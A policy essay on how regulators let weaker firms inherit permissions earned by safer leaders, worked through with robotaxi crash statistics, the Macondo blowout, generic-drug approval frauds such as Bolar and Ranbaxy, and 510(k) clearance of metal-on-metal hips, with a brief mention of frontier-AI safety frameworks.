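# Safety permissions based on the best developers' records and used by weaker ones: medicines, self-driving cars and frontier AI

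## How one developer's safety record becomes another's permission

Governments often decide what an industry may do by looking at the safety record of its most careful firms. Less careful firms can then get the same permission without doing the same work. Regulators of medicines, medical devices, chemicals and offshore drilling have long faced this problem. It has since arisen with self-driving cars, and legislators now face it with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models.

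At a US Senate Commerce Committee hearing on February 4, 2026, Jeff Farrah asked Congress for a federal policy framework for autonomous vehicles in general (*Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, 2026). Farrah heads the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, a trade group with more than thirty members, including Waymo, Zoox, Aurora, Uber and General Motors. He told the senators that members' vehicles had driven over 145 million autonomous miles on American public roads by May 2025, but the crash comparisons offered in support were for Waymo's vehicles. In San Francisco, Waymo's robotaxis had 0.87 injury crashes per million miles, against 8.04 for human drivers. The reinsurer Swiss Re found 76% fewer property damage claims over 3.8 million of Waymo's miles, and Waymo's own review of 56.7 million miles found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident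 monitoring* (2026) estimates that Waymo drove only around 49% of the 145 million miles. Its crash rates do not show how safely the other companies' vehicles drove the rest.

Farrah hid nothing, since the testimony names Waymo beside each of these figures. A federal framework could also still test every company separately. But a senator who hears the mileage and the crash rates within a few minutes can easily connect the two.

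Waymo is the leader here, meaning the developer with the best safety evidence in its industry at a given time. A leader need not be the largest firm or the most technically capable one. A laggard is a developer in the same industry whose safety evidence or practice is markedly weaker. Some of Waymo's competitors may be laggards, but nobody can tell from Waymo's figures. A class permission is a legal or informal permission that covers a whole category of developers or products without a separate test of each. An inherited permission is access that a developer gets because of evidence someone else produced. A permission is often both, since the first term refers to what the regulator did and the second to where the evidence came from.

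Exposure is the amount of activity that can cause harm, such as miles driven, patients treated or users served. A count of accidents means little without it, and exposure data for weaker developers are often missing. American operators must report crashes of automated vehicles to the federal road safety agency, but crash-rate studies also need mileage, so they cover only the operators that publish it, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out. That study compares types of crash instead of rates. This lets it include every operator that files reports, but it can't show which ones crash more often.

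### Four routes

A weaker developer can gain access on the strength of a better developer's record when a permission covers a whole class of products, or when a product is cleared because it resembles one already allowed. It can also gain access when someone offers an industry average as evidence, or when the rules require each firm to follow a standard that it writes for itself.

Offshore drilling provides a well-documented example of a class permission. US law requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of what they approve, but lets them exempt categories of action that do not normally have significant effects. The Minerals Management Service, which then regulated offshore oil, relied on two such exemptions when it approved BP's exploration plan and drilling permits for the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The well blew out on April 20, 2010, and the explosion and fire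 killed eleven crew members. According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies* (2010), the exemptions dated from 1981 and 1986, before deepwater drilling became widespread. The agency did not consider a catastrophic spill reasonably foreseeable because of the history of spills in US waters. That history combined the records of all operators and came mostly from shallower wells. The exemption for exploration plans made exceptions for relatively untested deep water, wildlife refuges and unusual technology, but not for operators with poor safety records.

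In the United States, a maker of medical devices can often get a new device onto the market by comparing it with a predicate device, one already on sale. The regulator compares the two products and may never look at much of what the first maker did to find and fix faults.

An industry average gives developers access less formally, by changing what officials and the public believe about a technology. The trade group NetChoice supports autonomous vehicles in general, arguing that they remove failures of human attention, and cites as evidence Waymo's 220.6 million miles without a human driver. GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, responded to a study of Waymo's crash rates by warning that officials should not delay such technologies in pursuit of a perfect record. It also wanted officials to have the tools to monitor performance, but these would help only if officials monitored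 each operator separately.

Recent AI laws require developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, a document that sets out which severe risks the developer tests for and what it will do about them. A careful firm's framework may persuade legislators that the duty itself protects the public, but a careless firm can meet the same duty with a thin framework. Checks on a company's own documents can be weak, as they were for BP's Macondo well. BP projected a worst-case spill of 162,000 barrels a day and cited its own response plan to show that it could handle 300,000. The agency's staff compared the two numbers, both of which came from BP.

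### When evidence transfers

Whether any of these routes is dangerous depends on what made the leader safe. A generic drug contains the same active ingredient as the original. If its maker can show bioequivalence, meaning that the generic delivers the ingredient to the body at the same rate and to the same extent, then the original's trials are also evidence about the generic, because they tested the same ingredient.

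Much safety depends instead on how a firm works, including how long it tests, whom it hires, whether its staff report bad news and whether anyone acts on it. Another firm can buy the same sensors or copy the same design without acquiring any of this conduct-dependent safety.

The national commission that investigated the Macondo disaster discussed this kind of safety in a chapter of its report titled *Changing Business as Usual*. Halliburton, BP's cementing contractor, had prepared cement that repeatedly failed Halliburton's own laboratory tests, and its managers let the job go ahead apparently without first getting good results. A regulator who knew everything about deepwater wells as a type could still have missed that. The commission also found that a firm can measure its own conduct badly. BP reported that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, but during those years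 it had three serious accidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland, an explosion that killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery, and the worst oil spill ever recorded on Alaska's North Slope. Management had watched the rate of individual injuries and neglected process safety, the procedures that prevent explosions and leaks.

For most products, only some of the safety evidence carries over from one developer to another. If one robotaxi company licensed another's complete driving system, some of the road evidence would still apply, but the evidence about maintenance, remote staff and incident reporting would not. Evidence can fail to transfer even within a single firm. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026), a study of insurance for self-driving fleets, treats each software release as a sudden change in the risk,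 so Waymo's mid-2023 system is a different risk from its mid-2024 system. Software trained mainly in Phoenix may also perform worse when it is first used in San Francisco.

### A pooled rate, worked through

Suppose that an industry has two robotaxi operators, and that human drivers have 1.0 serious crash per million miles. The numbers are invented.

| | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes per million miles | Serious crashes | Crashes human drivers would have had |
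|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 90 | 0.2 | 18 | 90 |
| Laggard | 10 | 2.0 | 20 | 10 |
| Both together | 100 | 0.38 | 38 | 100 |

The pooled rate of 0.38 correctly describes the whole fleet, which had 62 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had. But the laggard drove a tenth of the miles and caused 20 of the 38 crashes, making it twice as dangerous as a human driver. If human drivers had replaced the laggard's cars, the total would have been 28.

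How far could the laggard grow before the average gave it away? If its share of the miles is s, the pooled rate is

0.2 × (1 − s) + 2.0 × s = 0.2 + 1.8s

and this reaches 1.0 when s is 0.8 / 1.8, or about 44%. With the leader still at 90 million miles, the laggard would have to drive 72 million. By then it would have caused 144 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 72. A better leader makes the masking worse. If the leader never crashed at all, the laggard could have half of all the miles before the average passed the human rate.

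Pooling has respectable uses, though, and insurers do it every day. Under what actuaries call credibility theory, the estimate for one firm is a weighted average of its own record and the mean of the group. Jang gives the standard weight on the firm's own record as

Z = w / (w + K)

where w is the firm's exposure and K is the random variation within firms divided by the variation between them. A newcomer has no exposure, so its Z is zero and it starts at the group mean. This is an inherited record in its purest form, and for an insurer that has to quote some price it is a sensible start.

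Two things keep it sensible. First, the average counts each firm equally instead of weighting by miles, because a newcomer is one more firm. The average of 0.2 and 2.0 is therefore 1.1, slightly worse than a human driver. Second, the weight shifts to a firm's own record as it accumulates miles. In the example, K is about 1.4 million miles because the two firms differ so much, so after 10 million miles the laggard's own record would carry 88% of the weight. An insurer can raise the premium at the next renewal, but a class permission has no such adjustment unless someone writes one into it.

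Adjustment also needs data, and outsiders have little for most American operators. To estimate an industry-wide incident rate, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* starts from Waymo's roughly 170 million miles to the end of 2025 and scales them up by its share of the industry. One estimate of that share is 49%, based on mileage, and another is 68%, based on crash reports. The first implies that all other operators together drove about 177 million miles, and the second about 80 million. Even with an exact count of their crashes, their combined crash rate would therefore be uncertain by a factor of about two.

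### How much clean driving a firm needs

A firm that wants to rely on its own safety record can calculate how high its crash rate might still be. If each mile carries a small chance p of a serious crash, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p) to the power n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n. So if no event has occurred in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. A firm with a higher true rate would have had less than a 5% chance of driving n miles without a serious crash.

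Either operator in the example needs 3 million miles without a serious crash to show a rate below the human benchmark of 1.0 per million. The leader has about a 55% chance of managing this at the first attempt and the laggard about one in 400, so the test separates them well. A run of only 500,000 miles hardly separates them, because the laggard would get through its first 500,000 miles without a serious crash about 37% of the time. The upper bound after such a run is still 6 per million, six times the human rate.

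A firm needs 15 million crash-free miles to show that its crash rate is no higher than 0.2 per million miles, and 1.5 million to show that it is no higher than 2.0. Each firm would usually fail to prove its own true rate this way, because it should expect three crashes over that distance. Once crashes have happened, analysts usually calculate a confidence interval around the observed rate. For the leader's 18 crashes in 90 million miles, the 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.32 per million. For the laggard's 20 crashes in 10 million miles, it runs from about 1.2 to 3.1. The laggard's record is therefore enough to show that it is worse than human drivers, if somebody looks at that record separately.

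Drug safety specialists use the rule of three when a trial has found no cases of a suspected side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how they also apply it to subgroups of patients, such as one age group, in which case n counts only the patients in that subgroup. A company's fleet is likewise a subgroup of its industry, so the leader's 90 million miles don't count toward the laggard's n. Another guide for medical researchers, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse events whenever they report none. The same question applies to companies, since one that investigates its incidents poorly will look safer on record than it is.

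For deaths the distances become enormous. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. If R is the probability of getting through one mile without a failure and C is the desired confidence, the failure-free distance is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so R is 0.9999999891. With C at 95%, n is 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. The same calculation gives 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. The same fleet could drive those distances in two months and one month, respectively.

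These figures are minimums. One death during the test raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, and that showing a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance that the test detects the difference, would take 11 billion. The human death rate used as the benchmark also changes over time; it was 1.73 in 1994.

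When "Driving to Safety" appeared in 2016, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. NetChoice cites 220.6 million miles for Waymo in mid-2026. Even with no deaths, that distance would give an upper bound of about 1.36 deaths per 100 million miles, still above the 2013 human rate. Waymo should soon have enough miles for such a comparison, if it hasn't already. But it accumulated them by carrying passengers commercially, so it had permission to operate long before it had enough miles to prove its safety. A new entrant is in the position Google was in then, and its regulator will be tempted to rely on Waymo's miles because the entrant cannot supply its own in advance.

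The calculation also assumes that nothing important changes during the test miles. The international standard ISO 21448 uses the same formula to set test distances for driving systems, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains the conditions. The test routes must cover the relevant hazards. If a hazardous event occurs, the developer may have to modify the system and start a new test, because extending the old one would raise the chance of passing an unsafe system.

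Some safety engineers think Kalra and Paddock asked the question the wrong way. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for the field, one researcher objects that the RAND calculation ignores everything about a car except its accident-free miles. The researcher argues that nobody would develop such a vehicle without extensive precautions, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to engineers' prior confidence. This approach is more realistic, and it could reduce the miles a careful firm needs to drive. It does little for a firm that has skimped on design reviews, testing and staffing, because the prior confidence comes from these. Such a firm starts with less confidence and needs more miles.

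### Rival explanations

An inherited permission caused a weaker developer's accident only if the leading developer's evidence influenced the decision to let the weaker one in, and a separate test of the weaker one would probably have kept it out or changed how it worked. The accident could also have three other explanations.

Some weaker developers may have been able to operate because nobody faced an adequate entry test, not because of other developers' safety records. In 2023 OceanGate's submersible *Titan* imploded on a dive to the wreck of the *Titanic*, killing all five people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that existing regulations and voluntary guidance had enabled OceanGate to operate unsafely, and The Maritime Executive reports that the vessel would have faced more inspection if the Coast Guard had treated it as carrying paying passengers. OceanGate's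 chief executive, Stockton Rush, had earlier complained that the regulated submersible industry was "obscenely safe" because of its rules, as Outside recounts, but his company did not need that industry's good record because it faced no adequate test. The fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 raises the same doubt about whether the company relied on others' records.

A regulator that examines each company separately can still approve a bad one if the company conceals important facts. Because each company is already tested separately, the remedy is inspection and penalties for lying. Sometimes the information does not reach even the company's own management. In a survey on the Deepwater Horizon a few weeks before the Macondo blowout, 46% of participating crew members felt that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

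Or the leader may have been unsafe too, in which case holding every firm to its standard would have changed little. Macondo seems closer to this case. BP had had accidents elsewhere, but *Changing Business as Usual* reports that its recent drilling record in the Gulf of Mexico was excellent, and a regulator that judged BP on that record alone would probably have approved the well. Transocean and Halliburton, two of the industry's largest contractors, shared in the mistakes. The exemptions that covered Macondo were a class permission, but they applied the record of shallow wells to a deep one, and it is hard to find a weaker firm that relied on a leader's record.

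## Drug approval and what generic makers inherit

Every maker of generic drugs relies on another company's safety record, a practice US law has encouraged since 1984. Congress had earlier required drug companies to produce such records, but only after two disasters.

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug that patients had taken safely for some time as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze, and its laboratory checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance. More than 100 people died (Ballentine, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, 1981). A doctor who lost six patients wrote that "a great and reputable pharmaceutical firm" had recommended the product. No law required safety studies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could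 seize the medicine only because it was sold as an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to give the FDA evidence that each new drug was safe before they sold it.

Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not act on its application within 60 days. Thalidomide, a sedative, was already on sale in dozens of countries when an American company applied to sell it, but the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the evidence inadequate and kept refusing. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, which eventually affected thousands of babies. There were 17 such births in the United States because the company had already given the drug to 1,200 physicians. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* describes how Congress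 changed the law in 1962 to make companies prove effectiveness in controlled trials and wait for the FDA's approval. The new law also let the FDA set manufacturing standards and required it to inspect factories regularly.

### What a copy can borrow

These rules made new drugs expensive. Estimates of the average development cost range from hundreds of millions to several billion dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pharmaceutical Patent Disputes* (2025). A company copying an existing drug would have spent much of that money learning what doctors already knew. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce also objected on ethical grounds in *Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act of 1984* (1984), arguing that repeating the trials would mean giving some sick patients a placebo when an effective treatment existed.

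The law that followed, usually called the Hatch-Waxman Act, created an abbreviated application for generics. The applicant names an approved drug and shows that its product has the same active ingredient, strength, dosage form and route into the body, and that the two are bioequivalent. It also describes its manufacturing methods, facilities and quality controls. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the FDA may not require an abbreviated application to contain anything beyond what the statute lists.

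| Question | Who supplies the evidence |
|---|---|
| Does the ingredient work, and is it safe enough? | The original maker, from its clinical trials |
| Is the copy the same ingredient in the same form and strength? | The generic maker |
| Does the body absorb it at the same rate and to the same extent? | The generic maker, usually from a study in human volunteers |
| Can this factory make it properly? | The generic maker, with FDA inspectors checking |
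| Is the factory still making it properly years later? | The generic maker's own records, later inspections and complaints |

In a typical bioequivalence study, a few dozen healthy volunteers take both products at different times, and researchers measure how much of the drug reaches the blood. They calculate the total absorbed and the peak concentration. For each of these the FDA normally wants the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of generic to original to lie entirely between 0.80 and 1.25. On a logarithmic scale the interval is

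ln(r) ± t × s × √(2/n)

where r is the measured ratio, n is the number of volunteers, s is how much one person's absorption varies from dose to dose, and t is about 1.7. With 24 volunteers and an s of 0.2, the measured ratio has to fall between about 0.88 and 1.13. People sometimes say that a generic may differ from the original by 20%, but a product that really was 20% weaker would almost always fail.

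So the original maker's safety record is good evidence about a generic's molecule but much weaker evidence about the factory that makes it. Ball (2025), in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, separated design faults from manufacturing faults. George Ball, who studies product quality at Indiana University and previously spent 11 years managing production at FDA-regulated companies, told the senators that two firms can make the same design, one with well-trained staff and good raw materials and the other with poorly trained staff and equipment that is out of calibration. The original maker's trials can't show which kind of firm is making a generic. A bioequivalence study provides a little evidence, since it covers the batch that the volunteers took, but patients will be taking other batches for decades.

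Ball also argued that the Act assumes generic quality can be trusted after approval, with little or no checking. This overstates the law, which lets the FDA withdraw an approval if the application contained an untrue statement or if the company does not fix inadequate factory controls. But it fairly describes the market, where patients, pharmacists and insurers can't tell a well-made generic from a badly made one, so makers compete on price.

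The data are the other weak point, because the generic maker supplies them and has strong reasons to do so quickly. A generic applicant can challenge the original's patents by certifying that they are invalid or that its product does not infringe them. If the patent holder sues within 45 days, the FDA generally cannot approve the generic for 30 months while the case continues. The first applicant to make such a challenge gets a head start over other generics, regardless of how good its manufacturing is. The FDA cannot approve another abbreviated application for the same drug until 180 days after that applicant starts selling (Congressional Research Service, *Drug Pricing and the Law*, 2019).

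### Switched samples and paid reviewers

In June 1988 a House subcommittee heard allegations that FDA employees were favoring certain generic companies. *Follow-Up Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Generic Drug Approval Process*, a 1992 audit by the US health department's inspector general, describes how a reviewer could do this. Supervisors sometimes gave one reviewer several companies' applications for the same drug. The reviewer could tell one company about the faults in its application before its competitors learned of theirs, or could skim one application and go through the others exhaustively. Executives of Par Pharmaceutical and its subsidiary Quad paid FDA reviewers, and a judge fined the two companies a total of $400,400, according to *Par/Quad Fined Over $400,000 for Illegal Gratuities Paid by Former Execs* in the Pink Sheet, a drug industry newsletter.

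Other companies cheated on the bioequivalence test. Bolar and Vitarine both wanted to sell a generic version of Dyazide, SmithKline's blood pressure drug. The law intended them to rely on SmithKline's clinical trials, but both also sent the testing laboratory SmithKline's product in place of their own, without SmithKline's knowledge. A former official of the FDA's generics office recalls in Lachman Consultants' *With John Dingell's Departure from Congress, Maybe It Is Time to Reflect* (2014) that Bolar emptied the brand's capsules into Bolar shells. The laboratory was therefore comparing Dyazide with itself, and in a study of the size worked through above, a drug tested against itself would pass on each measure more than nine times in ten.

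An early warning came in 1982, when PharmaKinetics, a laboratory in Baltimore, refused to test tablets from Bolar because its staff could see that they did not look like a generic. The laboratory suspected that they were Mellaril, a brand-name psychiatric drug, and wrote to Bolar to say so. Bolar sent new tablets, the tests went ahead and the FDA approved the drug. The FDA found the letter only in 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2nd Generic Drug-Switching Case Reported*. A former PharmaKinetics executive later pleaded guilty to letting two Bolar executives swap samples at the laboratory just before FDA investigators visited in June 1989.

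Bolar pleaded guilty to 20 counts in March 1991 and agreed to pay a $10 million fine. Pink Sheet's *Bolar, Vitarine and Execs Raisfeld and Jordan Indicted for Conspiring to Fix* reports that Bolar sold more than $65 million of generic Dyazide between February 1988 and April 1989. The fine was about 15% of those sales. Vitarine's head of research and development went to prison for 27 months for substituting brand-name products for six of the company's generics. By July 1992, eight companies and 29 people, including five FDA employees, had pleaded guilty or been convicted.

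Some of the drugs may have been good. An FDA spokesman said that the version of Mellaril that Bolar eventually sold was "the real thing". The FDA also suspected a switch with an antibiotic for urinary infections, and the spokesman said the agency could not tell whether Bolar's product was equivalent to the brand. Without an honest comparison, there was no basis for applying the results of the brand's trials to Bolar's pills.

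This was both fraud and a case of inherited permission. The FDA did test every applicant, and a company willing to lie might have faked full clinical trials too. But the short route made lying easy, because a company only had to swap a few capsules to claim the benefit of trials that had taken another company years.

### Ranbaxy and the first-filer prize

On May 13, 2013, the American subsidiary of Ranbaxy, an Indian generic maker, pleaded guilty to seven felonies. The company admitted that it had made and distributed adulterated drugs from two plants in India, Paonta Sahib and Dewas, failed to file required reports and made false statements to the FDA, according to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013). A drug can be legally "adulterated" even if nobody added anything to it. The civil suit alleged that the strength, purity or quality of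 Ranbaxy's drugs fell below the FDA's standards, according to the Alaska Department of Law's *Ranbaxy Pays $500 Million To Resolve Adulterated Drugs Claims* (2013).

Ranbaxy paid $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims. About $49 million of this went to Dinesh Thakur, a former executive who had reported the false data, according to the Associated Press' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* (2013). Thakur said the company had known of the problems and failed to correct them. His lawyer described him as the original source of the information behind the government's earlier actions, which would mean the case began with an insider rather than an inspection.

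Ranbaxy had also been the first to file for a generic version of atorvastatin, the best-selling cholesterol drug that Pfizer sold as Lipitor. The FDA had blocked imports from the two plants in 2008, and in 2009 it stopped reviewing applications that depended on data from Paonta Sahib. In November 2011 it nevertheless approved Ranbaxy's atorvastatin, for manufacture in New Jersey, and Ranbaxy got its 180 days. The next month the company set aside $500 million for the penalties it expected (Reuters, *Ranbaxy pleads guilty, to pay $500 mln in US settlement*, 2013).

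The guilty plea concerned other drugs, so it doesn't show that the atorvastatin was bad. The FDA also risked keeping other companies' cheap atorvastatin off the market if it delayed Ranbaxy's application, because the 180 days begin only when the first filer starts selling. Still, rewarding the first filer creates a bad incentive. A company that invents its stability data, which show how long a drug keeps on the shelf, can file at once instead of waiting months for real results, and that head start could be worth a great deal.

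Ranbaxy was entitled to rely on Pfizer's trials, but the FDA still depended on Ranbaxy for honest records of its own.

### Debarment, data checks and sample rules

Congress responded to the 1989 scandal with the *Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992*. If a company is convicted of a federal felony connected with an abbreviated application, the government must bar it from submitting more for one to ten years. A second offense within ten years makes the ban permanent. A person convicted of a felony connected with drug approval or regulation may never again work in any capacity for a company that has an approved drug or has applied for one. The government can also refuse a company's new applications for up to 18 months during a criminal investigation, and can suspend sales of drugs whose approval may have been affected by fraud. It must lift the suspension if patients would otherwise not have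 enough of the drug.

The penalties for individuals are more interesting because, if safety depends on how people behave, a dishonest executive is a risk at whichever company hires him next, and a ban on him still applies there. In January 1994 the FDA debarred David Brancato, one of its own former reviewers, who had taken illegal payments, and in November it debarred Ashok Patel, an executive at Par. A generic company's former president who had bribed an FDA official challenged his lifetime ban and lost in a federal appeals court in 1995 (*44 F.3d 489*, opinion by Judge Coffey).

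The FDA had meanwhile written its own policy on fraud and bribery, now known as the Application Integrity Policy. When the agency finds a pattern of false statements, it can stop presuming that the applicant's figures are honest and suspend its scientific review of the affected applications until someone has checked the data. It applied the policy to Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib plant in 2009 but left the rest of the company free to continue.

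Two other changes dealt directly with the tricks of the 1980s. From November 1990, companies and laboratories had to keep samples of the products used in bioequivalence tests for five years so that the FDA could test them itself. From June 1992, the FDA assigned applications to the next available reviewer, a change it had been slow to make. The inspector general's auditors found that, well after the scandal broke, five competing companies' applications for the painkiller ketoprofen had arrived on the same day and a supervisor had given all five to the same reviewer, against the FDA's stated policy.

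None of this prevented a later fraud at Cetero, a testing company whose Houston laboratory ran bioequivalence studies for many drugmakers. The FDA concluded that studies done there between April 2005 and August 2009 might be worthless. It had approved about 100 drugs, 81 of them generics, based at least partly on the laboratory's work, according to Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*. A drugmaker that had done nothing wrong could therefore still lack reliable evidence that its product matched the original.

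### How good are generics now?

For a long time nobody could answer this question well, partly because the FDA treats the location of a drug's factory as confidential. Noh, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?*, got around the problem by extracting factory identifiers from a database of drug labels. They then matched generics with the same active ingredient, dosage form and route of administration, so that the drugs in each comparison shared a design. For each drug, they counted the serious adverse events, such as hospitalization, disability and death, recorded in the FDA's database.

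A study compared 1,284 drugs from emerging economies, 93% of them from India, with 1,159 equivalents from advanced economies, according to Rheumatology Republic's *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks*. Generics from India had 54% more serious adverse events than equivalents from the United States. Older generics accounted for the difference. Ball, a co-author of the study, thinks this is because prices fall as a generic ages, giving makers more reason to cut costs.

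The finding fits the theory, but it has limits. Anyone can report an adverse event, and a report does not show that the drug caused it. The database also counts reports rather than patients, so the comparison depends on how well the researchers adjusted for how much of each drug people took. Ball concedes that the data are imperfect but argues that the errors should be random, which would tend to hide a difference rather than create one. That holds only if the errors are unrelated to where a drug was made. They would not cancel out if, for instance, sicker patients were more likely to get the cheapest version.

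The figure is also a national average, so it can't identify the bad factories, and an Indian plant with excellent controls would share the blame for other plants' failures. Averaging hurts the good firm here, whereas it helps the weaker firm when the crash rates of the two robotaxi companies are pooled.

Inspections check individual factories, but how much they reveal depends on whether the factory is warned. The FDA has usually inspected American plants with little or no warning, while plants in India and China often got weeks or months of notice. In a working paper that Ball described to the Senate, he and his colleagues compared unannounced inspections from a recent FDA trial in India with earlier announced inspections of the same plants. The odds of the worst grade were nearly three and a half times as high when inspections were unannounced. If one in ten announced inspections had resulted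 in that grade, more than one in four unannounced inspections would. Some plants may have deteriorated between the two visits, but that probably doesn't explain all of such a large increase.

Despite these problems, generics save a great deal of money. Generics and the equivalent copies of biological drugs filled 90% of US prescriptions in 2024 but accounted for only 12% of spending on prescription drugs, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group. By those figures, the average brand-name prescription costs about 66 times as much as the average generic one. The ratio overstates the saving on any particular drug, since many brand-name products are new medicines with no generic version. Even so, requiring every maker of a copy to repeat the original trials is not a plausible alternative. Most generic makers have had no part in the scandals, and the difference that Noh and colleagues found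 came from older products, so their study gives little reason to distrust newer Indian generics as a group.

Dependence on generics also makes a bad maker hard to remove. In June 2025 ProPublica reported that the FDA had banned imports from certain foreign factories, mostly in India, but then exempted more than 150 of their drugs or ingredients over about twelve years. The FDA said the exemptions were meant to prevent shortages, a concern that also limits its power to suspend drugs under the 1992 Act. It did not routinely test the exempted drugs or track whether they had harmed anyone. ProPublica found more than 600 complaints in FDA files about exempted drugs from three of the factories, and later counted more than 8,000 in all.

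The FDA cautions that the drugs may not have caused the problems in these complaints. It told ProPublica that it believed the drugs were safe and that it had required the makers to run extra quality checks before shipping them. Most of the factories have since made the necessary repairs and regained normal access. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center for many years, said of the exemptions, "We felt we didn't have to make it a public thing."

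Patients therefore could not have avoided these drugs. Ball wants labels to show the country of manufacture and a quality rating of one to five stars, based on risk scores the FDA already holds. He and his colleagues ran an experiment with thousands of consumers and pharmacists, who strongly preferred American drugs to Indian and Chinese ones when labels showed only the country. When labels also showed stars, people preferred a five-star Indian or Chinese drug to a three-star American one.

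## Medical devices cleared by resemblance to earlier ones

A generic drug maker has to copy a drug's molecule before it can rely on the original's trials, but a device maker can rely on its product's resemblance to an earlier device. Most devices that the FDA reviews reach the American market by this route, called 510(k) after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker compares the new device with the earlier one, known as the predicate, and the FDA must agree that the two are "substantially equivalent".

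### What counts as equivalent

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 divided devices into three classes. Class I held low-risk products such as toothbrushes, class II held moderate-risk ones such as infusion pumps, and class III held high-risk devices and any not yet classified. Congress intended class III devices to go through premarket approval, which requires the maker to give clinical evidence that its own device is safe and effective. Other devices would need only a comparison with existing ones. This had some logic in 1976, because hospitals were full of devices that the government had never reviewed and that would stay on sale, so demanding trials only for new devices would have protected the makers of old ones from competition.

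A maker using 510(k) must notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling the device, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Best Practices for Selecting Predicate Devices*. The maker picks the predicate, which can be its own earlier model or a competitor's and may itself have come through 510(k). The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and either the same technological characteristics or different ones that raise no different questions about safety and effectiveness. If the characteristics differ, the maker must supply data showing that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Those data usually come from laboratory tests. The FDA can ask for clinical data when these can't settle whether a difference matters, but it usually doesn't.

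Sometimes the FDA had hardly any testing to review. In December 2004 it cleared a metal hip system made by Biomet, which described the technology as similar or identical to that of its predicates. The summary in the FDA's file (2004) has "None provided" under both non-clinical and clinical testing.

Premarket approval is far more demanding, but even it does not always involve randomized trials, according to Rita Redberg, a UCSF cardiologist who studies device regulation (UCSF, 2013).

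Under 510(k), small differences can add up. Suppose that reviewers cannot notice when a device fails 5% more often than its predicate, and that every new model is worse by exactly that much. If the first device has a failure rate of r, then after n generations the rate is

r × 1.05ⁿ

After 14 generations it has almost doubled, although every model passed its comparison. The numbers are invented, and real devices often improve from one model to the next. But the procedure doesn't require anyone to compare the newest model with the first. Generic drugs avoid this drift because each one normally has to match the original brand-name drug, not another generic.

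The 1976 law also let high-risk (class III) devices use 510(k) temporarily if their type was already on the market, until the FDA either moved the type to a lower class or required premarket approval. In 1990 Congress told the agency to set a schedule for making these decisions, but 19 types were still using the temporary arrangement at the end of 2012. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a research review, cites Government Accountability Office figures showing that the FDA cleared 228 class III submissions through 510(k) between 2003 and 2007. Over the same years it approved about 170 original applications for premarket approval, the route Congress had designed for high-risk devices.

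### The ancestry of a metal hip

Most artificial hips have a plastic or ceramic lining in the socket. In a metal-on-metal hip, a metal ball turns in a metal cup. Surgeons hoped this design would last longer and dislocate less often in active patients. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, made one called the ASR XL Acetabular Cup System. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study.

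*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) uses FDA documents to trace the earlier devices on which the implant's clearance depended. It lists 95, going back more than five decades, including 52 versions of the cup and 15 heads and sleeves.

For the latest device in the chain, DePuy argued that its hip resembled earlier ones in its surface, its metal-on-metal joint and the size of its ball, which was similar but larger. Each feature had a predicate, but no earlier device had combined all three. The researchers called this a "split predicate", according to *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Comparing features one at a time can't show how they behave together, and the size of a joint's ball affects how its metal surfaces wear.

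The earliest predicates were the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash, three artificial hips that surgeons had used before 1976. These did have a clinical record, but it was bad. Manufacturers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients needed revision surgery (to replace or repair the implant) much more often than with other hips. They could still legally serve as predicates, because a device lost that status only if the FDA had formally removed it from the market or a court had found it adulterated or misbranded.

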